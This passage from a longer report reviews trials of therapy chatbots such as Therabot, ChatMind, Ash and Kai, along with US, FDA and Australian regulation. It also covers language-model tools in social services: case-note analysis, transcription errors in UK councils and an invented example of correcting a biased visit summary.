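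Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one in every 2,000 replies. That is a low rate, but it is also about one correction for every eight people given the app. At the same rate per person, a service with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections every eight weeks, and someone would have to find the replies that needed correcting. The trial therefore tested Therabot with close human supervision. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, says that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

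### What a waiting list leaves open

People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet. They may be disappointed, or put off other efforts to get better because help is coming. People with a new app may expect to improve, and so may answer a questionnaire about their mood more hopefully. The Mental Elf points out that nobody in the Therabot trial was blind to who had the chatbot. Therabot users also got daily prompts and a reason to think about their problems for a few minutes. A diary with daily reminders might have produced some of the same benefit.

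The trial also can't show whether the training dialogues mattered. ChatGPT might have done as well or nearly as well, or it might have made some people worse. Jacobson compares the results to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but the trial didn't assign any participants to a therapist. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health itself says future trials should include an active control and a similar amount of in-person therapy.

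Older evidence doesn't fill the gap. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes the evidence for purpose-built chatbots as limited but growing, and strongest for those that predate language models. Those older chatbots mostly chose from prewritten replies. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with young people, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.43 standard deviations on average, but the result for generative chatbots was too uncertain to be statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a similar average effect on depression, 0.40, and almost none on anxiety.

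### A specialised app against ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), compared a therapy app with a general chatbot, which the Therabot trial did not do. They assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind, ChatGPT or no intervention. ChatMind offers solution-focused therapy, a brief approach in which the client works out a small next step. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapist.

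Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than they did among the people who got nothing. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

The trial was too small to show that specialisation makes no difference. The researchers had calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 1.24 standard deviations, but few treatments differ from each other by that much. The difference in depression scores was 0.19 points in ChatMind's favour, with a plausible range from 2.59 points in its favour to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's. Judging by the width of that range, the trial had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 3.4 points, or 0.6 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as Therabot's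 advantage over a waiting list.

A trial would need about 390 people in each of two groups at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If 40% dropped out, it would have to start with about 1,300 people in total. Kuta and colleagues had 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, and many did not finish. The paper's text says 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but its participant table implies only 71.

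The comparison was also uneven in ways unrelated to therapy. ChatMind users needed a promotional code and had to follow a set format, and 39% of them completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT users. The lead researcher worked for the company that owns ChatMind and had helped develop it, although researchers outside the company analysed the data. Participants were not in psychiatric treatment and had not sought it, so the results may not apply to people who are seriously ill.

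ChatMind's makers adapted a general model through prompts and the structure of the app, and the paper describes no fine-tuning. The trial therefore tested one set of instructions and can't show what training on counselling dialogues or clinicians' preferences would add. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, also says in Spichak's *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (2026) that the study didn't use "a specially designed foundation model".

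### A year with Ash

Slingshot AI's model has had much more specialised training. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained a general-purpose model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts related to mental health. The study, whose researchers include Slingshot employees, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year.

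After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and both improvements lasted to twelve months. Loneliness also fell, and people reported seeing others more often, which is some reassurance for anyone who fears that a chatbot will replace a user's friends. But everyone in the study used Ash, so we can't tell how they would have done without it. People tend to download such an app when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway.

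In an earlier version of the Ash study, with 305 people, the average depression score fell by 5.3 points in ten weeks, from 15.5 to 10.2. People on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks. The two groups weren't the same, so the difference between these numbers doesn't measure Ash's effect, but much of the improvement with Ash could plausibly have happened without it. Hull and colleagues compare their results with an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials. Therabot's waiting list probably improved by more than that, by roughly 27% if its starting score was similar to the Ash group's.

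Averages also don't show how many people Ash failed to help. When the researchers sorted users by how their symptoms, social support and activity changed together, 57.2% fell into a group that hardly improved, compared with 48.2% in the earlier version. Users who formed a stronger alliance with Ash early on tended to do better, as did some of those who used it more. But people who feel an app working have a good reason to keep using it, so this doesn't show that more use would help the rest.

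The study included only people who had answered at least one later questionnaire, which left out anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and left. It also excluded people with psychosis, severe substance problems or active suicidal thoughts, for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

### Trials with another treatment for comparison

The largest of the trials from 2026 compared a chatbot with face-to-face therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot platform called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list for 12 weeks. The therapy groups met weekly for 90 minutes with licensed psychologists, while students assigned to Kai could write to it at any time, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

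Students who used Kai improved by 2.17 points more on a 21-point anxiety scale than those in group therapy, and by 2.15 points more than those on a waiting list. Group therapy had therefore done no better for anxiety than waiting, though twelve weeks with a psychologist ought to achieve more than that. The groups may have suited these students badly, or many students may have skipped them. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how Kai would compare with good therapy.

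The comparison with the waiting list is more solid because of the trial's size. Kai reduced depression by two points more than waiting, and wellbeing improved as well. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups. The effects on anxiety and depression are smaller than the smallest changes a patient would notice, which Kuta and colleagues cite as about 3.7 and 3.3 points, respectively, though an average can be small because some people benefit a lot and others not at all. According to a news release about the trial, a human support team was available around the clock, and the system alerted it to signs of acute distress.

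In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) gave their control group a standard CBT workbook as a PDF. This design is useful because both groups get the therapy's content, so any difference between them would have to come from how the app delivers it. The researchers work for or with Limbic, which makes the app. The title refers to increased engagement, which is weak evidence of benefit.

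None of these trials compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so researchers can show that a product helps but not that fine-tuning is the reason.

### The dispute over purpose-built models

Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, thinks the case for specialised models is nearly self-evident. In *Chatbot Safety*, he compares using a general-purpose model as a therapist to performing surgery with a Swiss Army knife. He relies on Slingshot's safety audit, which reported lower rates of harmful replies, and accepts that evidence on effectiveness is limited. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *AI Mental Health Care* (2026) also calls the distinction between general-purpose and specialised models critical.

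Newer results from Hull and colleagues add to the safety argument. Without its safeguards, Ash scored 1.39 for concern on the ten-point scale of SIM-VAIL, the test with thirty simulated vulnerable users. The median for nine general-purpose models was 4.48. A second judge from another family of models gave both higher scores, but the gap was similar. However, some of the nine models were old, and the best of the nine did far better than the median.

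Jacobson goes further than Insel. He told Spichak that general-purpose models "can very often produce direct harm", for instance by feeding the need for reassurance in OCD. He also said his group has internal data showing that Therabot is superior, but will not test it against the other models because using them can be profoundly unsafe.

His worry about safety is reasonable, but internal data can't settle a public dispute, especially when they come from the people who built the product. Researchers could also avoid the ethical problem by recruiting people who already use ChatGPT for support, offering Therabot to half of them at random, and letting the others carry on as before. Nobody would start using a general-purpose chatbot because of the trial, and staff could monitor both groups for signs of danger.

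John Torous doubts that specialised products are better. He told Spichak that newer general models are quickly getting bigger and safer, so companies selling mental health models will have to test them against publicly available ones "to do a better job of justifying themselves". The burden of proof should fall on these companies because they claim an advantage. But a general-purpose model can be safer than last year's and still not be good enough. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* reviewed 66 studies and found such models most promising for structured tasks like summarising notes. It found the evidence much less convincing for risk assessment, crisis response and therapy, and too uncertain to justify routine use without supervision.

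Nelson, Kalinich and Torous (2026) have since rejected the choice between specialised and general-purpose models in a *JAMA* article titled *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. There are good reasons to agree. ChatMind, Ash and Therabot could all claim to be specialised, yet ChatMind is a set of prompts, Ash is a retrained model with layers of safeguards, and Therabot had staff checking its replies. A general-purpose chatbot with a well-tested crisis protocol could easily be safer than a "therapy" app with none. Someone choosing a product for a clinic would learn more by asking how it performs with that clinic's patients, who responds when it fails, and whether anyone has measured the results.

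A developer deciding whether to spend a year collecting clinicians' annotations needs to know whether fine-tuning on them would help users more than careful prompting alone. The cleanest trial would give two groups the same app, base model and safeguards, with equally careful prompts, but fine-tune the model for only one group. If both groups did equally well, the developer might do more good by spending the money on human support.

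### What the FDA and Australia's regulator want shown

In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. Software is a device if its maker says it will treat depression. An app marketed as helping people manage stress can usually pass as a low-risk wellness product, which the FDA generally leaves alone. A company can therefore avoid having to run a trial by making weaker claims, even if people use the app in the same way.

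On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not yet authorised any. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, and then riskier versions, such as one available without a prescription. The FDA asked about the benefits and risks, the evidence a maker should provide before release, and how the maker should monitor the device afterwards. The panel's advice doesn't bind the FDA.

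In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription depression app that offers memory exercises and short therapy lessons to people already taking antidepressants. Rejoyn's trial used a sham app as the control, so both groups had something to do on their phones. A chatbot's maker could use a pleasant chatbot that avoids therapy as the control, but talking to it might help lonely people and so make the real product look less effective. Reviewers can also read all of Rejoyn's lessons, which are fixed in advance, but they can't read every reply a chatbot might write.

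Therabot's results would be a start on such an application, but the agency would still have questions about longer use, rare harms, and what happens when staff stop reading the replies. Even if none of its 106 users had suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration may treat general-purpose models used for medical purposes as devices. According to Williams and colleagues, it gives developers a choice to either prevent users from seeking health support through their products or show that the products are safe for it. The first option would be hard to implement without turning away people who have nowhere else to go. The second would require a company such as OpenAI to produce evidence about a use it never advertised. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, supports regulation on this basis because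 millions of people already rely on general-purpose chatbots for support, whatever their makers call them.

### Four US state laws

Illinois, Nevada, Utah and California passed laws in 2025 that affect chatbots used for support. The laws differ in which products they cover and what they require.

| State | Main restriction | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Professionals must review AI-written treatment plans and get consent before AI records or transcribes a session |
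| Nevada | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or offer AI that does so | Professionals who use AI for administrative work must check the output |
| Utah | Makers of mental health chatbots may not sell users' identifiable health data, and face limits on advertising | The chatbot must disclose that it is AI |
| California | Companies may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The protocol must refer users at risk to crisis services, and the company must publish it |

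The Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, took effect in August 2025 and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It makes no exception for a chatbot that has done well in a trial. A clinic can use AI to help with scheduling or notes, but it can't let Therabot conduct therapy on its own. Nevada's AB 406 is similar, with penalties of up to $15,000.

Such bans protect people from products like the Character.AI bot that called itself a licensed therapist. They could also push some people towards general-purpose chatbots if companies withdraw purpose-built apps, as happened with Ash in the UK. Nobody has yet properly compared the two kinds of product, so we don't know whether those people would be worse off.

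Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, gives companies a reason to collect evidence. A company gains a legal defence against some claims if it files a detailed policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover how licensed therapists are involved and how the company regularly tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding if taken literally, because therapy can also do harm and few trials measure how often. Spichak reports that Utah has also approved a pilot of a Legion Health tool that uses a language model to refill psychiatric prescriptions.

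California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by whether the system can meet a user's social needs, so it may well cover some general-purpose products. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a company could report thousands of referrals without knowing whether anyone called. Insel notes that there is little evidence that displaying a crisis number works.

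None of the four laws requires a company to show that users get better. Torous told JMIR that clear, enforceable standards are needed to change what companies have an incentive to build. A law that counts crisis referrals will give companies an incentive to make them.

### Judging a model that keeps changing

Kuta and colleagues tested ChatGPT between late 2024 and early 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. By the time they published the trial in 2026, OpenAI had replaced that model. A chatbot can change substantially while keeping its name, so trial results may not apply to later versions in the way that a drug trial's results apply to later batches of the same molecule.

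The FDA already lets manufacturers make some changes to a device without a new application, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can make those changes once the agency authorises the plan. This works well for correcting a helpline number or improving a detector for suicide risk, but much less well for switching to a new base model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways in which the new model's replies will differ.

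Williams and colleagues argue that evidence from a single point in time is not enough for systems whose replies vary, which is partly why alignment plausibility includes monitoring after release. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* also calls for continuous, independent oversight. Monitoring can catch dangerous replies, but it doesn't show whether a new version still relieves depression.

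A developer could check whether a new version is worse than the old one without repeating the original trial. It would first test the new version on simulated users and past failures, and have clinicians compare the two versions' replies without knowing which was which. If the new version passed, the developer would give it to a random half of consenting users and ask both groups to complete the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, after several weeks. If scores varied as much as in the Therabot trial, roughly 570 people on each version would need to finish to rule out the new version being worse by a full point. A popular app could recruit that many quickly, and could go back to the old version if the results were bad.

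That comparison would not be enough to detect rare harms, as OpenAI's trouble in comparing versions on real traffic shows. Detecting a difference in suicide attempts might take hundreds of thousands of users, so the developer would still have to rely on tests, clinicians' reading of conversations and reports from users and families. The comparison would also not show whether the old version worked, so that version needs a proper trial first.

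How well a trial's results apply to a later version depends on what has changed, and the model may not be the most important part. In the 2025 Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies. The trial would be imperfect evidence about a release that kept those staff but used a newer base model. If a company kept the old model and dismissed the staff, no trial would have tested what patients were getting, even though the software was identical.

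## Field studies in social services

Social workers can hold powers that therapists lack. In child protection, a worker can ask a court to remove a child, so a parent may have to cooperate with someone they didn't choose and can't dismiss. The worker's notes also reach more people than a therapist's. They are passed from one worker to the next, a judge may read them as evidence, and the child may ask to see them twenty years later.

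A case also usually has more than one client. A mother may want more time with her son, his father may want her to have less, and the boy may want something he hasn't told anyone. This makes it hard to train a model on users' approval, because a summary that pleases the mother could mislead the court. In most of the field research, the model assists staff and never talks to the family, so the people a mistake would hurt most may not know it happened.

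### Tracking families' progress in Canada

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports on work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. The agency, where two of the researchers work, supplied 52,748 case notes on 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. Most families also had a service plan with objectives, such as parents settling conflicts peacefully, and concrete activities, such as a father learning to control his anger.

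The researchers first used BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings, to find subjects common to the notes and plans. They merged its topics into broad themes such as health, custody, and parenting and visits, and the agency's staff corrected the groupings. About three-quarters of the objectives used stock wording, so the researchers measured progress using the activities, which were more specific to each family.

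They then ran a small Llama model on local computers, so that no records left their control. The model read about 6,000 notes from 100 cases, summarised each one, and answered yes or no to whether the note showed work or progress on an activity in the family's plan. One researcher answered the same question for every note, consulting the agency's staff about difficult ones.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
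|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model missed relatively few relevant notes but marked too many irrelevant ones as relevant. Its error rates imply that about one in five marked notes was irrelevant in the shortest cases, and about one in three in the longest. A worker would have to read all the marked notes to find out which were irrelevant.

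A better prompt or a list of local terms might fix some of the errors. Because the researchers had removed names, the model often couldn't identify which parent a note was about. When a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to accept any note about safety. It also failed to connect a hospital's initials and "Form 1", a mental health term, with a plan for mental health treatment.

Other errors came from the plans. In the longest cases, new problems such as drug use or an arrest often made the plan outdated. For example, a plan might still require a father to spend more time with his child when he is under house arrest. A worker who spent that month rearranging custody would be doing her job, but would appear to be making no progress.

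The hardest notes required a social worker's discretion. One plan called for separated parents to use a mediator, but they argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The agency's staff said managers might not count this as work on the plan, because mediation wasn't her job. They also said it might count, because caseworkers often do such things to build trust. More training data wouldn't settle the question until the agency decided what to count.

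Moon and colleagues conclude that language models can help workers see how a case is developing and where it departs from the plan. The themes the model assigned to each note showed that, in the longest cases, new concerns about health and legal trouble displaced planned work. The agency's staff thought that future tools might use such a pattern to prompt a worker to revisit a plan. But the researchers had picked out the relevant notes by hand before the model labelled them, and they only spot-checked the themes, so the study doesn't show that the model could have found the departures by itself. The study also looked back at closed cases, so it couldn't test whether prompting caseworkers would have changed what they did. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of algorithmic allocation under scarcity, has since used the same method on these records, so its measure of progress probably contains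 some of the same errors.

Small local models do better on narrower questions. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI to identify the drugs mentioned as a problem in records of US child maltreatment investigations. A human reviewer confirmed all of the sampled records the model had flagged for alcohol or opioids and 99% of those for cannabis or stimulants, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. In one record, the model mistook acid used to prepare crack cocaine for LSD. Still, a drug name such as "heroin" has the same meaning in nearly every record, unlike "progress", which depends on the family, the plan and the date.

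Neither team fine-tuned its model, so neither study shows whether training on social work records would help with the harder task.

### AI transcription in UK councils

In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of tools that record a conversation and turn it into a case note or assessment. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a care law organisation, the researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, and covered 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Parker (2026), one of the institute's directors, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 councils were using one such tool in 2025. One reason for the demand, Parker writes, is that social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support.

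One of the institute's researchers described the results at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents. Others saved two or three minutes at a time, and some saved no time because they checked every line. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and some could finish work on time for the first time in years.

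These accounts come from people who had chosen to use the tools, so they may not predict what others would gain. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week. The council then trained 1,100 people, but only about 300 use the tool regularly. The other 800 may include many whose work it doesn't suit.

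In the most alarming error in the study, a tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" although the client had never mentioned it, according to a social worker quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The social worker caught the mistake before it reached the file. Another had seen wrong names and a passage about someone's cat on a child's file. Some drafts were stiff and academic, and one social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific".

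Social workers are responsible for catching these errors, but some spend hours checking while others skim for two minutes and paste the text into the council's system. No interviewee told the institute of errors in their own records, though some had seen them in colleagues' work. Interviews can't measure how common the errors are, because people can't report errors they don't notice. Parker points out that subtle gender bias in a summary would be harder to spot than an obvious falsehood.

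As Parker acknowledges, the drafts might still be as good as what a tired social worker would write alone. A council could test this by recording a sample of visits, with the families' agreement, and randomly assigning workers to use the tool or write their own notes. Independent readers would then check the final records against the recordings for omissions and invented details.

Few councils collect anything like this. They mostly measure hours saved, and one manager wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Exceptions included councils that involved people with experience of care in thorough evaluations. If a council fills every saved hour with another visit,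 workers will have less time for the checking that is supposed to make the tool safe.

Councils also disagree about when social workers may use the tools. Some forbid them in statutory assessments, while others allow them if the person consents and the worker reviews the text. Some police forces ban them from joint meetings. Social workers often have to decide for themselves whether to use them, for instance when a child has bad memories of recorded police interviews.

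The people who receive care seem willing to accept the tools under certain conditions. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another an AI tool wrote a summary that the worker checked, and in a third the AI tool wrote a summary with no mention of a check. Carers judged the third version much more harshly on almost every measure. They rated the checked summary above handwritten notes for transparency, but below them for privacy and for treating someone as a person. The experiment measured how carers reacted to being told about a check, which could be as brief as a two-minute skim.

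By the summer of 2026 councils were still unsure what a proper check involves. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and council staff in July and August. Consent was the most prominent theme, but some participants worried about tools that interpret as well as transcribe. If a woman says she is tired and the draft records that she "presents with low mood", the worker reads the tool's interpretation before forming their own. Participants also feared that newly qualified staff would never learn to analyse a case if software always wrote the first version. These are the concerns of people who chose to take part, not measured effects, but a comparison of word-for-word accuracy would miss such problems.

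### What US social workers use

Social workers in the US often use general-purpose AI tools. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a University of Texas study, surveyed 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that 63.5% had used AI in their current job. While 44.7% used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, only 11.9% used a tool made for human services.

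Respondents most often used AI for writing, with 32.5% using it for letters and reports and 29.1% for clinical documentation. Fewer used it for tasks closer to decisions about clients: 12% to come up with interventions, 4.7% to assess a client's mental health and 4.2% to predict risk. Many said they lacked training or were unsure what was appropriate.

The survey probably doesn't represent the whole profession, because it was distributed through a professional association and two government departments, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. More than half of the respondents were clinical social workers or psychotherapists, but the share using AI was similar among those in child welfare and family services, at 60.6%. The behavior of general-purpose models matters in this field too, since even a carefully adapted case-note model would not help clients whose social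 worker uses ChatGPT.

### Deciding which uses are safe enough

In *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025) propose ranking each use of AI by how sensitive the data are, how closely a professional can oversee the result, and how much a mistake could affect a client. Treatment planning and risk prediction would rank high, while searching an agency's policies would usually rank low because staff can check the answer against the original document. They would not let AI independently decide where a child lives, whether someone qualifies for benefits, or what diagnosis a client has.

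The ranking is a sensible start, but it may make summaries look safer than they are. The paper treats summarising as less prone to fabrication than creative writing, because the facts are already in the text, and says that a summary either captures the key points or misses them. The invented suicidal thoughts in the Ada Lovelace study show that summaries can contain serious fabrications, and Moon and colleagues' reluctant mediator shows that two professionals can disagree about what the key points are. An agency should therefore rank a summary by what people will do with it, since a summary for a custody hearing carries very different risks from one of a staff meeting, even if the same software produces both.

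The same paper recommends models that run on an organisation's own computers. Its researchers routinely use them to sort 50,000 case notes in 48 hours, whereas a person spending two minutes on each note would need nearly 1,700 hours. Local models keep confidential records away from outside companies and let an agency use the same version for as long as it likes. However, the agency needs someone who can maintain the system, and families may not have agreed to this use of their records. The small model that struggled with long cases in Canada ran locally, so an agency may also have to choose between privacy and accuracy.

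Moon and colleagues want agencies to involve practitioners before anyone builds a tool, including in decisions about where not to use one. They suggest that managers and frontline staff agree on how to judge the tool, which would have exposed the dispute about mediation early. Their own partnership included the agency's staff, but families appear only through what caseworkers wrote about them. A parent might have defined progress differently, perhaps as getting a clear answer about when the case would close.

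An Australian toolkit gives more attention to the people who receive services. In *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, Henman, Fay and colleagues (2025) ask social services to consider how a system might cause new trauma or revive old trauma. One of their concerns is a case from late 2024, which Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI is being used in social services*. A child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT to draft documents, and ChatGPT called a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy". The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI from child protection work.

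The toolkit has a short assessment of ten questions and two longer ones, about the type of service and the type of technology, according to slides its developers presented to the Australian Evaluation Society. Sample questions include whether clients helped to design the system and whether they can opt out. The developers drew on past cases of harm and on workshops with service providers. ADM+S, the research centre behind the toolkit, planned to try it on cases from family services, domestic violence services and welfare payments.

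Asking these questions early could prevent a bad purchase. A service that asked whether people can opt out would have to plan for a child who doesn't want to be recorded. But the organisation answers the questions about itself, and a "yes" can mean very little. For example, a parent under investigation may be allowed to refuse a recording but fear that refusing will look uncooperative.

None of this research tested a chatbot that clients use themselves. Maitra and colleagues mention chatbots that give employment advice, and cite Tessa as an example of harm. A chatbot for benefits claimants or people facing homelessness would need its own tests, because good results in drafting case notes would not show whether its answers match current local rules or whether it tells users when it lacks that information. Nor would they show whether the chat leaves traces on a phone that an abuser might check,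 which would matter in domestic abuse cases.

### Correcting a summary of a missed visit

One of the ambiguous cases in Moon and colleagues' study involved a parent who kept cancelling visits with a child living elsewhere. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and only later did they form a pattern. Suppose a caseworker in a similar, invented case writes this note:

> The 4 pm visit on Tuesday 14th didn't go ahead. Mum texted at 2.40 to say the bus wasn't running and asked for Friday. Nobody is free to supervise on Friday, so I will look for another slot. This is the third visit this month not to happen. She cancelled on the 3rd because her shift changed, and we cancelled on the 8th because I was off sick. The foster carer says Leo had his shoes on by 3 and was quiet at tea.

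A general-purpose model might summarise it like this:

> Mother failed to attend a scheduled visit, her third missed this month, which suggests she is not engaging consistently with the service plan. Leo was distressed by her absence. Her commitment to contact should be monitored.

It reads like a professional record, and a busy worker could approve it in seconds, though one who read it carefully would object to nearly all of it.

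| Words in the summary | The social worker's feedback |
|---|---|
| "failed to attend" | She cancelled 80 minutes ahead, gave a reason and asked for another day. Include all three. |
| "the third missed visit" | This sounds as if she missed all three. She cancelled two and we cancelled one. |
| "inconsistent engagement" | The note doesn't say this. It's a judgement for me to make, with my reasons. |
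| "distressed by her absence" | The foster carer said he was quiet. Say who told us, and don't guess why. |
| "should be monitored" | I didn't recommend this. The next step in the note is ours, to find another slot. |

Her corrected version might read:

> The visit on the 14th did not take place. Leo's mother texted at 2.40 pm to say her bus was not running, and asked for Friday. The agency had nobody free to supervise on Friday and is looking for another time. Three visits have not taken place this month. She cancelled two and the agency cancelled one. The foster carer said Leo had his shoes on an hour early and was quiet at tea.

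A developer could use the two summaries as a pair for preference training, but should keep the feedback with them, as in the situated annotation that Arzberger and colleagues propose. Without the reasons given in the feedback, someone assembling the data might conclude that social workers just prefer longer summaries.

The developer would also need an example in which a summary is too kind. Suppose the mother has cancelled five of the last six visits, each time for a believable reason. A summary that described only the latest bus problem could hide this important pattern from Leo's next worker. The preferred version should list the five dates near the beginning and include a question for the caseworker about whether the plan needs a review, without suggesting that the mother doesn't care. To write it, the model needs the record of earlier visits as well as the latest note. Ordinary software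 could count the cancellations from the agency's calendar more reliably than a language model could infer them from prose.

Social workers' corrections can also be biased. The sentence saying the agency had nobody free on Friday reflects badly on the agency, and some workers would delete it. If enough of them did, a model trained on their edits would learn to record parents' cancellations and leave out the agency's. Leo's mother is the person most likely to notice the omission, so she should be able to read the summary and add her own account before anyone relies on it in court.
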